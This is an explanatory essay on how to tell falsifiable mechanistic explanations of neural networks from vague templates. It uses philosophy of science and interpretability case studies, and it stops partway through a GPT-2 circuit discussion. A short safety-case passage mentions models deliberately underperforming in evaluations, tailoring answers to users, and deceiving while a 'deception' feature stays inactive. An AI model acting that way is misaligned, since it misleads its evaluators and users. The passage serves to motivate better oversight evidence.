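# How to tell a falsifiable mechanistic explanation of a neural network from a loose template

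## What a mechanistic explanation says about a network

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the parts inside a neural network produce its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the weights, billions of them in a modern language model, until the outputs are good enough. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a web of connections too dense for any human to decipher easily. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the developers of its Claude models do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

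A mechanistic explanation describes which parts of a network produce a behaviour, what each part does and how they combine. Some explanations are precise enough for an experiment to contradict. Others leave so much unspecified that they would fit almost any result, and it can be hard for a reader to tell the two kinds apart.

### Layers, neurons, heads and activations

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates. Within a layer, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple fixed function and outputs one number. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the tokens before it, then adds a weighted sum of information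 from their positions to the token's list. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token.

A part's activation is the number, or list of numbers, that it outputs on a given input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input.

A researcher who has the model's files can see all of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. The researcher can even produce a complete explanation of a single output by printing every multiplication that led to it. Formally, that printout proves that this input gives this output, but it is as long as the computation itself, covers only one prompt, and doesn't help predict the output for another. The researcher still needs a shorter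 description, at the level of an algorithm, that holds across many inputs.

Examining a network's parts one at a time does not produce a mechanistic explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. Guessing the algorithm from the task is also unreliable. A person would do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by adding and carrying, but one small transformer learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

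### Three statements about one behaviour

A language model given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" may answer "Austin". This describes the model's behaviour but not its mechanism. The model might have stored the pair Dallas–Austin from its training text, or it might first identify Texas and then its capital. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one relies on a sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut.

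A statement about location goes further by specifying which activations in which layers correlate with "Texas" while the model processes this prompt. Researchers usually establish such correlations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. But a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

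A mechanistic explanation has to identify which parts of a network cause its answer and how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced an internal step at which the model represents Texas, between reading "Dallas" and answering "Austin". When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had merely stored the pair Dallas–Austin, the replacement should not have changed the answer in this way, so the experiment could have contradicted the explanation that the model first identifies the state and then its capital.

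Researchers can easily mistake evidence of location for evidence of cause. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Removing a set of five attention heads cut the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. For other kinds of prompt, the largest reduction was a factor of about 1.6. A simple classifier could read task information from the heads, and restoring the leading head's original activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude from these results that the leading head carries the operation, addition or subtraction.

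Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the probability of the addition answer by a factor of about 3.4. But an activation copied from a prompt that asked for the same computation in different words raised it by a factor of about 3.8, so whatever the head carries is broader than "add". Quirke ran the full version of this test in roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. The result is evidence against one specific role for the heads tested, but it doesn't undermine the simpler finding that they matter, and some part of these models may still hold a portable "add" signal.

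*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that, in such cases, only the part of an effect specific to a variable is evidence that the model uses that variable, because the rest would appear whatever the variable was. Researchers overlook this when they find that a few components account for most of an effect, that changing activations changes the output, or that they can predict the variable from the activations, and take any of these findings as proof that the model uses it.

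### Features, circuits and interventions

The Texas step is an example of a feature, which is a direction or unit in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for some property of the input. A direction is a pattern across many neurons that can be strongly present, weakly present or absent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that the literature uses "feature" both for the thing inside the model and for the property outside it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In this report, "feature" always means the thing inside the model.

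Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from it. Each entry in the long list is a candidate feature, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it. The rebuilt activations don't fully match the originals. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The entries also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one. The tool may not even be necessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues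 found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give an equally sparse description.

A feature's name is a hypothesis, and the data behind it may fit another name just as well. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article "el", and it could be either a "doctor" neuron or a "male" neuron. If it detects doctors, the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias; if it detects males, the model simply marks gender. No sentence from the training data can distinguish these two explanations, but one about a male nurse could.

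A circuit is a set of parts and connections that carries out a particular task. *Zoom In* (2020) proposed that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms. To find a circuit, researchers commonly remove parts of the network and check whether it can still do the task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes one such procedure, which fixes each discarded part at its average activation and keeps only the parts the task requires. The paper uses models with far fewer connections than usual, because a neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others. A list of the remaining parts and their connections doesn't explain what each part does, so researchers still have to propose a function for each one and test it.

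Researchers test a mechanistic explanation with interventions, which change a network's activations to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a part's contribution. Patching, or swapping, replaces a part's activation with the one it had on another prompt. For example, a researcher might take activations from "the capital of Italy is" and insert them into "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the patched part carries information that differs between the two prompts. This swap can't show whether the part also carries information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city. Causal scrubbing extends patching to every swap that the explanation implies should preserve the network's behavior.

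### A loose statement and a precise one

Take an invented attention head, head 6 in layer 9 of some language model, and an invented description of it: "This head helps track context." Now a second description, equally invented:

> On prompts of the form "The capital of [country] is", head 6 in layer 9 carries the identity of the country to the final token. Replacing the head's output at the final token with its output from a prompt about another country will change the model's answer to that country's capital in at least 400 of 500 prompt pairs. Replacing it with the head's output from a differently worded prompt about the same country will change the answer in at most 25 of 500.

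The second version specifies the head, the information, the inputs and the expected effect, and it includes a control. The table compares both versions with some possible experimental results.

| Observation | "Helps track context" | The precise statement |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the country from the head's output | Survives | Survives |
| Removing the head leaves the answers unchanged | Survives: other heads may compensate | Survives: it makes no prediction about removal |
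| The swap between countries gives the new capital in 430 of 500 pairs | Survives | Survives this test |
| The same swap succeeds in 60 of 500 pairs | Survives: the "context" may be something else | Contradicted |
| The same-country swap changes the answer in 200 of 500 pairs | Survives: wording is context too | Contradicted |

The loose statement in the middle column cannot fail any of the tests, because "context" picks out no particular information and "helps" specifies no amount. It may be true, and it does no harm as a note on where to look next, but a reader learns nothing about the head from the fact that it passed five tests. The precise statement makes no prediction in the second row, so an experimenter would have to extend it before a removal test could count for or against it.

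Published claims are often closer to the first kind than their technical vocabulary suggests. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives the example "this head is an induction head", which means that the head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. A sceptic cannot tell from that sentence alone whether a researcher has found the mechanism or fitted an explanation to noise. The paper proposes setting a numerical pass mark before the analysis. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests a common format in which every claim lists its network parts, the connections between them, the interventions and the measured outcomes.

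### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn these intuitions into a definition. A valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation concerns the network itself, the function from input text to next-token probabilities. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a rule for choosing among the probable tokens and perhaps a search tool or a second model, so an explanation based on the chatbot's written reasoning is system-level.

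An explanation is *ontic* if the entities in it exist in the model. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

*Causal-mechanistic* explanations go step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law but leaves out the steps. A mechanistic explanation is that heating makes the rod's atoms vibrate more, so they sit further apart. Correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice-cream sales, are not causal-mechanistic explanations, and neither are statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood".

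In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define an explanation as *falsifiable* if it yields testable predictions. This condition is separate from the causal one. For example, sorting a model's inputs into clusters and predicting its behaviour from the cluster gives testable predictions without describing its mechanism. Under this definition, an explanation is either falsifiable or not, although falsifiable explanations can differ greatly in how much they rule out.

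By this standard, the precise statement about head 6 is incomplete. It is model-level, refers to a real component and is falsifiable. But it only describes how the country's identity moves to the last token, not how "France" becomes "Paris". Under a strict reading of the ban on gaps, it is a fragment of an explanation, which is probably the right way to think of most claims about single heads.

The ontic condition is the most contestable of the four. Although heads certainly exist, no direct test shows that features do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede this but argue, borrowing from the philosophy of science, that if an explanation correctly predicts activations layer after layer, even under interventions, it would be a miracle if its entities corresponded to nothing. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts, since biologists explain the same animal through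 organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. The dispute matters less for judging a claim than it may seem, because both sides look to predictions and interventions for support. The miracle argument does not support a loose description, which has made no successful predictions to explain.

The definition also separates two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, even if its intermediate steps are wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose intermediate steps match as well. A stored list of capitals would be behaviourally faithful because it gives "Austin", but it would miss the Texas step.

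### Safety cases and internal evidence

The difference between matching outputs and matching steps matters in practice when a developer must argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. Other safety-critical industries, including aerospace and carmaking, have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. A safety case needs the argument as much as the evidence, and Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without reasoning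 to show why the evidence supports it.

Most evidence about AI models comes from watching what they do in tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence, which explains model behaviour, as a further type. It is valuable mainly because behavioural tests may miss dangerous behaviour. Testers can try only some inputs, and a model might deliberately underperform in an evaluation or tailor its answers to what the user already believes. If researchers could identify the mechanism behind such conduct, they might detect it in a model whose test results show no problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not simply because they did not crash when tested. They are writing about how developers build AI systems rather than about neurons, but similar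 reasoning applies to mechanistic evidence, since knowing why a failure does not happen can help predict whether it will happen in conditions that nobody tested.

Internal evidence can do this only if it is about causes. Suppose a developer reports that a "deception" feature stayed inactive throughout testing. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it may be hard to distinguish features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that produce it. This confusion is tolerable in a monitor that raises alarms, since flagging both will still help to catch the mechanisms that produce deception. It is much more serious when the developer claims that the model is not deceiving anyone, because a feature that responds only to descriptions of deception in a text could stay inactive while the model deceived its user.

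## How much an explanation rules out

No experiment could refute the claim that head 6 "helps track context", because the claim rules out no result. Philosophers of science have worried about such claims for about a century, first in psychology and politics and later in biology. Their work offers several ways to measure how much a mechanistic claim rules out.

### Theories as prohibitions

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls describing a child to Alfred Adler, a psychologist who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Adler explained the case at once, although he had never seen the child. Popper also considered two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save a child. Adler's theory fits both, since each man may have needed to prove that he dared to do what he did. Freud's theory also fits both, through repression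 in the first man and sublimation in the second. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would not fit. Observing behaviour therefore could not test the theories, although their admirers took this fit as the best argument for them.

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, so that stars close to the Sun in the sky should appear slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers can check this by photographing such stars during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift in 1919, but the theory would have failed if the photographs had shown none, as people before Einstein would have expected. Popper concluded that a good scientific theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. A confirmation counts only if it comes from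 a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail.

A large language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, so someone who knew nothing about head 6 would expect most answers to stay the same after a swap. That makes it risky to predict that at least 400 of 500 answers will change. Predicting only that removing the head will have some effect on the output is safe, because removing almost any head shifts some probabilities a little.

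Popper adds that falsifiability comes in degrees. Two claims are easiest to compare when one rules out everything the other does and more. For example, the claim that head 6 carries the country's identity on every prompt that asks for a capital rules out more than the same claim restricted to prompts of the form "The capital of [country] is", because it covers more cases. It also rules out more than the claim that head 6 carries some geographical information on every prompt that asks for a capital, because a head that carried only the continent would contradict the country claim but not the geographical one. This method can't rank the restricted claim against the geographical one, because each rules out results that the other allows.

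Before any test, a claim that rules out more is less likely to be true. The claim that head 6 carries the country's identity can't be more probable than the claim that it carries geographical information, because the first implies the second. An author who mainly wants to avoid being wrong therefore has a reason to be vague.

### What vagueness costs

Probabilities allow comparisons that lists of forbidden results do not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the precision of an explanation as

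> Prec(*E*) = 𝔼[log P(*x* | *E*)]

Here *E* is the explanation, *x* is a possible set of results, P(*x* | *E*) is the probability of those results if the explanation is true, and 𝔼 is an average over possible results. Precision is high when an explanation assigns most of the probability to a few possible results.

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes, such as ten ranges for the number of answers that a swap changes. A vague account gives each outcome a probability of 0.1. A precise account gives 0.9 to one outcome and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other nine, about 0.011 each. With natural logarithms, the vague account has a precision of −2.30 and the precise account has a precision of −0.54. A precision of 0 would mean complete certainty about the outcome.

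These figures weight each outcome by its probability under the account being scored, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that precision is calculated on the assumption that the explanation is true. Their formula does not specify the weights. If all ten outcomes were weighted equally, the precise account would score −4.06 and rank as less precise than the vague one.

Precision measures only how narrowly an account predicts the result. Once the result is known, the likelihood ratio shows which account the evidence supports. If the precise account's favoured outcome occurs, the evidence supports that account by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Any other outcome supports the vague account by 0.1 to 0.011, also 9 to 1. The table adds two more invented accounts and compares each with the vague one.

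| Account | Probability of the favoured outcome | Probability of each other outcome | If the favoured outcome occurs | If another outcome occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0.2 | 0.089 | 2 to 1 for | 1.1 to 1 against |
| Precise | 0.9 | 0.011 | 9 to 1 for | 9 to 1 against |
| Very bold | 0.99 | 0.0011 | 9.9 to 1 for | 90 to 1 against |

Vagueness lowers both the risk and the reward. The hedged account loses almost no support when it is wrong, but it would need more than three successes to gain as much support as the precise account gains from one. The last row shows why Popper should not be read as calling for maximum boldness. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 barely increases the reward and makes the penalty ten times as large, so an author does best to state the probabilities that the evidence so far justifies.

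The same arithmetic shows the problem with a loose template. Suppose "helps track context" has ten equally plausible readings, and each assigns a probability of 0.9 to a different one of ten outcomes. Averaged over the readings, every outcome has a probability of 0.1, so the template is equivalent to the vague account. After the experiment, its author can pick the reading that fits and claim that the description gave the result a 90% chance, which overstates the support for the description ninefold.

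The experiment may still help the author choose which reading to pursue. If one of the ten readings is correct, the result raises the probability of the one that fits it from 0.1 to 0.9. But the result provides no evidence that any of the ten is correct, because the template would have fitted any outcome equally well.

### Sketches and filler terms

Explanations of mechanisms are often vague because they name a part without specifying what it does. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver calls an incomplete model of a mechanism a sketch. Scientists sometimes mark the gaps in a sketch with black boxes or question marks, and sometimes cover them with filler terms, which suggest an activity without describing it in detail. Craver's examples include "encode", "process" and "represent", which are all common verbs in interpretability research.

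Filler terms are harmless as long as everyone treats them as placeholders. They mislead when people forget that a word like "encode" stood for a process nobody had identified, and come to believe they understand it. More precisely, then, a loose template is a sketch that uses filler terms where parts of the mechanism are missing and doesn't specify which ways of filling those gaps are excluded.

A short description may be a mechanism schema rather than a sketch. Both leave out detail, but whoever wrote a schema could supply it on request. Biologists can say that DNA "codes" for a protein because they know the steps that the word abbreviates. The same word may be filler in a field where those steps are unknown, so a reader can test it by asking for the steps it stands for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be "runnable", meaning detailed enough that someone could turn them into a working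 program. "Head 6 copies the country's identity to the final token" comes close, because a programmer would be missing only the format of the identity, whereas "helps track context" is too vague to program at all.

An explanation can meet this demand without describing every multiplication. Williams and colleagues describe mechanisms as nested, so a neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity in one explanation and explain it through ion channels in another. An explanation of a language model can likewise treat "copies" as basic, provided that the term implies a definite result when someone changes the copied activation.

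### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

A model can forbid a great deal and still say little about mechanism. Craver's main example is the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who in 1952 published equations for the electrical impulse in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. For instance, they wrote the potassium current as

> G_K *n*⁴ (V − V_K)

G_K is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, and the bracket is the difference between the membrane's voltage and the voltage at which there is no net flow of potassium. The variable *n* changes with voltage and time. The full set of equations predicts the impulse's shape, size, speed and threshold, and any of these predictions could have been wrong.

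Hodgkin and Huxley nevertheless denied that their equations explained the impulse. They chose *n* and similar variables to fit the measurements, and wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour just as well. They tentatively pictured charged particles moving within the membrane to let ions through, but held that the success of the equations was no evidence for this mechanism.

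In Craver's terms, a how-possibly model describes parts that could produce a behaviour if they existed. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it, and how-plausibly models lie between the two, depending on how well they fit what scientists know about the parts. For example, a slide rule multiplies using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply this way, so it is only a how-possibly model of how they do it. Adding and carrying is likewise only a how-possibly model of the small transformer that learned modular addition by Fourier methods. It gives the right answers, so predictions about answers alone could not show that it is the wrong mechanism. A mechanistic claim must therefore rule out some possible findings about the network's internal parts.

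In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), the philosopher James Woodward tests whether a claim about parts explains anything by asking whether it can be used to answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His essay *Explanation* describes a case that fails this test. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills dissolve, enter his bloodstream and undergo real chemical changes, but they don't explain the outcome, because it would have been the same without them.

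Woodward makes a related point about a gas that expands into a larger container. Even a record of every molecule's path would not explain the final pressure well. A vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure, and the record doesn't show which changes in the starting conditions would have led to a different one. The printout of every multiplication behind a single output of a language model has the same defect. The two swaps proposed for head 6 address it by testing which changes alter the answer.

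Craver defends mechanisms on similar grounds, citing Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees. The chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without letting it fall into a trap in the floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick from the end furthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept following this rule. The rule predicted success in the original set-up but did not explain why it worked or when it would stop mattering. An explanation of a language model based on patterns in its test results can fail in the same way when conditions change.

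Describing parts and their interactions isn't enough either. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that, for any phenomenon, an enormous range of models represent a system as organised parts that change according to dynamic principles, but only a handful of them explain the phenomenon well. The objection is especially strong for neural networks, because a researcher can group the same neurons and attention heads into parts in very many ways. Choosing among these descriptions requires a further standard.

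### Explanations that are hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take one such standard from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary as well as falsifiable. They adapt his example of the seasons. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is consistent with any pattern of seasons. In another Greek story, the world turns cold once a year because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone visits Hades. This story predicts that winter comes everywhere at the same time, which is false, because Australia has summer during the Greek winter. But the story is also easy to vary, since a different goddess with a different grievance would give the same prediction. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so the Sun's rays fall more directly on one hemisphere for half the year and on the other for the other half. This explanation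 is hard to vary because changing the tilt changes what it predicts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the idea as a score:

> hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − k(*E*)

Acc(*E*), or accuracy, is the probability that the explanation gives to the data already collected, and k(*E*) measures the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to its text would raise its score. A small edit is a short series of insertions, deletions, substitutions or transpositions of symbols. Adding an exception to cover an awkward result increases both accuracy and complexity, so it raises the score only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity.

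Replacing Persephone with another daughter changes neither the myth's accuracy nor its complexity, so the myth's score stays the same. If the definition allows a local maximum to tie with its neighbours, this interchangeability does not disqualify the myth, even though Deutsch objects to exactly that. A stricter definition would require every neighbouring version to score lower. Even then, a local maximum could be a poor explanation with no better version nearby.

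The complexity measure k leaves a larger question open. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three candidates: the number of entities in the explanation, its length in bits given what the reader already knows, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can rank the same explanations differently, and in general no procedure can calculate the last of them. Nor does the formula settle how much extra accuracy should justify one more entity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call the right measure of simplicity an open question for the field. (Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about performance, use the computation needed to check the proof.)

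Researchers usually judge the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder's explanation by how few features are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging it by description length instead helps prevent one feature from splitting needlessly into several, and gives a principled way to choose the number of features. They also warn that some features help rebuild a network's activations but have little effect on its output. The values of these features are in effect free parameters, and adding features without a clear reason adds more such parameters.

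Until researchers agree on a measure, hv(*E*) can't settle disputes between explanations. A reader can still apply the idea behind it by deleting or replacing each term in an explanation and checking whether any prediction changes. Replacing "context" with "topic" or "background" in the loose description of head 6 changes no predictions. In the precise statement, replacing "country" with "continent" changes the predicted result of a swap between France and Italy.

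### Blaming the assumptions

The physicist Pierre Duhem and, later, the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions about instruments, methods and conditions, and when it fails, logic alone does not show whether the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is wrong.

In interpretability, a defender can blame a failed prediction on many assumptions other than the explanation itself. If removing a head has no effect, or too large an effect, the ablation method may be responsible. Setting an activation to zero can give later layers an input unlike any in training, while setting it to its average preserves whatever the prompts have in common. The dataset may include countries whose capitals the model has not learned. If the explanation refers to features, the sparse autoencoder may have missed the relevant one.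 All of these problems occur, so a defender who raises one may have a valid objection.

Popper accepts that people can always rescue a theory by adding or reinterpreting an assumption, but argues that an ad hoc rescue lowers the theory's scientific status. He says Marx's followers started with testable predictions about the coming revolution and, when these failed, reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

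When a prediction fails, how much we should doubt each assumption behind it depends on how credible that assumption was beforehand. Suppose the precise statement about head 6 has a probability of 0.6, the assumption that the swap works as intended has a probability of 0.9, and the two are independent. Suppose also that the predicted result appears only if both are true, and always appears when they are. If the prediction fails, the probability of the statement falls to 0.13 and that of the assumption only to 0.78. Had the assumption also started at 0.6, both would have fallen to about 0.38. A researcher who has already checked that the swap works on a network whose mechanism is known therefore has much less reason to blame the method.

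Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a measure of how ad hoc a rescue is, based on work by the philosopher Samuel Schindler:

> Adhoc = P(*H*) − P(*H* | *E*, *B*)

*E* is the original explanation, *B* is the background theory, and *H* is the hypothesis added to rescue *E*, which must make the awkward result more probable. The measure is positive when *E* and *B* together make *H* less likely than it would otherwise be. Suppose that swapping head 6 changes the answer in only 60 of 500 pairs, and someone defending the explanation replies that another head carries the same information. If such backups have a probability of 0.3 in general but only 0.05 given an explanation that treated head 6 as the main route, the score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. If the explanation had mentioned redundancy from the start, it would have made a backup more likely, and the score would be negative. These numbers are invented,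 and in practice people would have to estimate the probabilities, so the measure is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it.

### Why researchers need sketches

The historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Imre Lakatos raised a broader objection to Popper. Scientists often keep a promising theory despite results that contradict it, and many successful theories would have been lost if their supporters had dropped them at the first failure. Lakatos proposed judging a research programme over time, as a series of theories that share a core and differ in their auxiliary assumptions. He called a programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of the predictions succeed, and degenerating if the repairs only accommodate known results.

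When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the calculated position. They later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but never found it. Both proposals were legitimate when astronomers made them, because observers could test each one by looking in a specific place.

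The proposal that head 6 has a backup can also meet Lakatos's standard if it makes a new prediction. Saying that other parts of the network must be compensating only accounts for the failed swap. A defender could instead say that head 8 in the same layer carries the same information, so swapping both heads together will change at least 400 of 500 answers. This rules out a result that the original statement allowed, and if the prediction fails, the defender can't cite head 8 again to explain the failure.

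Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate accuracy from fruitfulness in a similar way. Accuracy concerns the data an explanation was built to fit, while fruitfulness is the probability the explanation assigns to data nobody had when it was built. The new data may be more prompts of the same type, or observations nobody would have thought to make without the explanation. Swapping heads 6 and 8 together is of the second kind, so it is a harder test of the repair than another 500 single swaps.

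Lakatos's standard sets no deadline, however. A programme that has predicted nothing new for five years may still recover, and its supporters can always ask for more time. The possibility of recovery is a reason to let them keep working, but it is not evidence for their current description.

Exploratory research would be impossible if every idea had to begin as a precise claim. *Mechanisms and Models*, a chapter on explanation in biology, describes the discovery of mechanisms as a long process of generating, testing and revising sketches and schemas. Williams and colleagues add that studies of behaviour can suggest sketches for neural networks, especially studies of edge cases and of how a model fails. Even Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology, though he denied that their clinical observations confirmed it.

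In later research on the nerve impulse, a sketch became an explanation. Around 1965, some biophysicists began to speak of "channels" that let ions through the membrane. Craver recounts that for years, prominent scientists stood up at meetings and asked anyone who used the word to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. In 1969 Kenneth Cole, a leading figure in the field, warned the physiologist Bertil Hille against pushing the channel arguments too far. Biochemists eventually isolated the channels, which are proteins. The sceptics had been too cautious about the idea, though they were right that the word explained nothing yet. One success doesn't show how often sketches succeed, and Hodgkin and Huxley had to abandon an earlier model, in which carriers moved ions across the membrane, because it did not fit their measurements.

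"Channel" became more than a filler term because Hille and others specified what they meant by it. They proposed that ions pass through water-filled pores, that the pores are proteins, that sodium and potassium use different ones, that gates open and close them, and that certain drugs block them by plugging the hole. Each proposal could have been wrong independently of the others, and experiments could rule out the alternatives one at a time. A researcher who suspects that head 6 "helps track context" can likewise list the country, the prompt's wording and its language as separate candidates for what the head carries, then swap one at a time while holding the others fixed.

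## Writing the claim so that a result can contradict it

Splitting "context" into country, wording and language gives an experimenter something to swap, but a testable claim needs more than a list of candidates. It should specify:

1. the behaviour, and the number that measures it
2. the inputs on which the claim holds
3. the parts of the network involved, at the level at which the experimenter will change them (heads, neurons or single connections)
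4. the information each part carries
5. what does not matter, meaning the changes that should leave the behaviour alone
6. the size of effect expected from a stated intervention
7. the result that would count as failure

Authors can explore freely while they fill in this list, but they have to settle all of it before they see the decisive data. Those data can't come from the prompts they used to find the mechanism, because they chose the parts that worked on those prompts. Without the fifth item, a head that carries far more than claimed could still pass, as the heads in Quirke's clock-time experiments would have.

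### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In the best-studied example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs a task called indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object.

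Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

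A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads in seven groups carry it out.

| Group | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | Notice at the second "John" that the name has occurred already, and pass on where |
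| Induction heads | Do the same by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring this information to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Push against the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over when the name movers are missing |

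They found these heads by working backwards from the output. At each step they replaced a head's activation with its value on a prompt containing three unrelated names, along chosen routes only, and looked for large drops in the logit difference. They then tested the proposed roles. For example, if a name mover copies whatever it attends to, its output should favour the name it reads. In a simulation, the input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

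One of their claims fits the checklist especially well:

> On prompts from the 15 templates, the duplicate token and induction heads carry the position of the first "John", not the name itself. Replacing their output with output that signals a different position will lower the logit difference by at least 80% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Replacing it with output from a prompt that has other names in the same positions will lower the logit difference by at most 10% of that drop. The claim fails if either prediction fails.

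Wang and colleagues measured at least 88% for the change of position and less than 8% for the change of names. The thresholds in the passage were invented with those results already known, so the passage shows the form of a testable claim but adds no evidence for this one.

### What the three criteria forbid

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit as a whole by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Here *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and F(*C*) is the average logit difference when only the circuit's heads work normally and every other head is held at its average activation on prompts with three different names.

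Faithfulness requires the gap between the model's performance and the circuit's, |F(*M*) − F(*C*)|, to be small, so a circuit that can't do the task alone fails. The gap was 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

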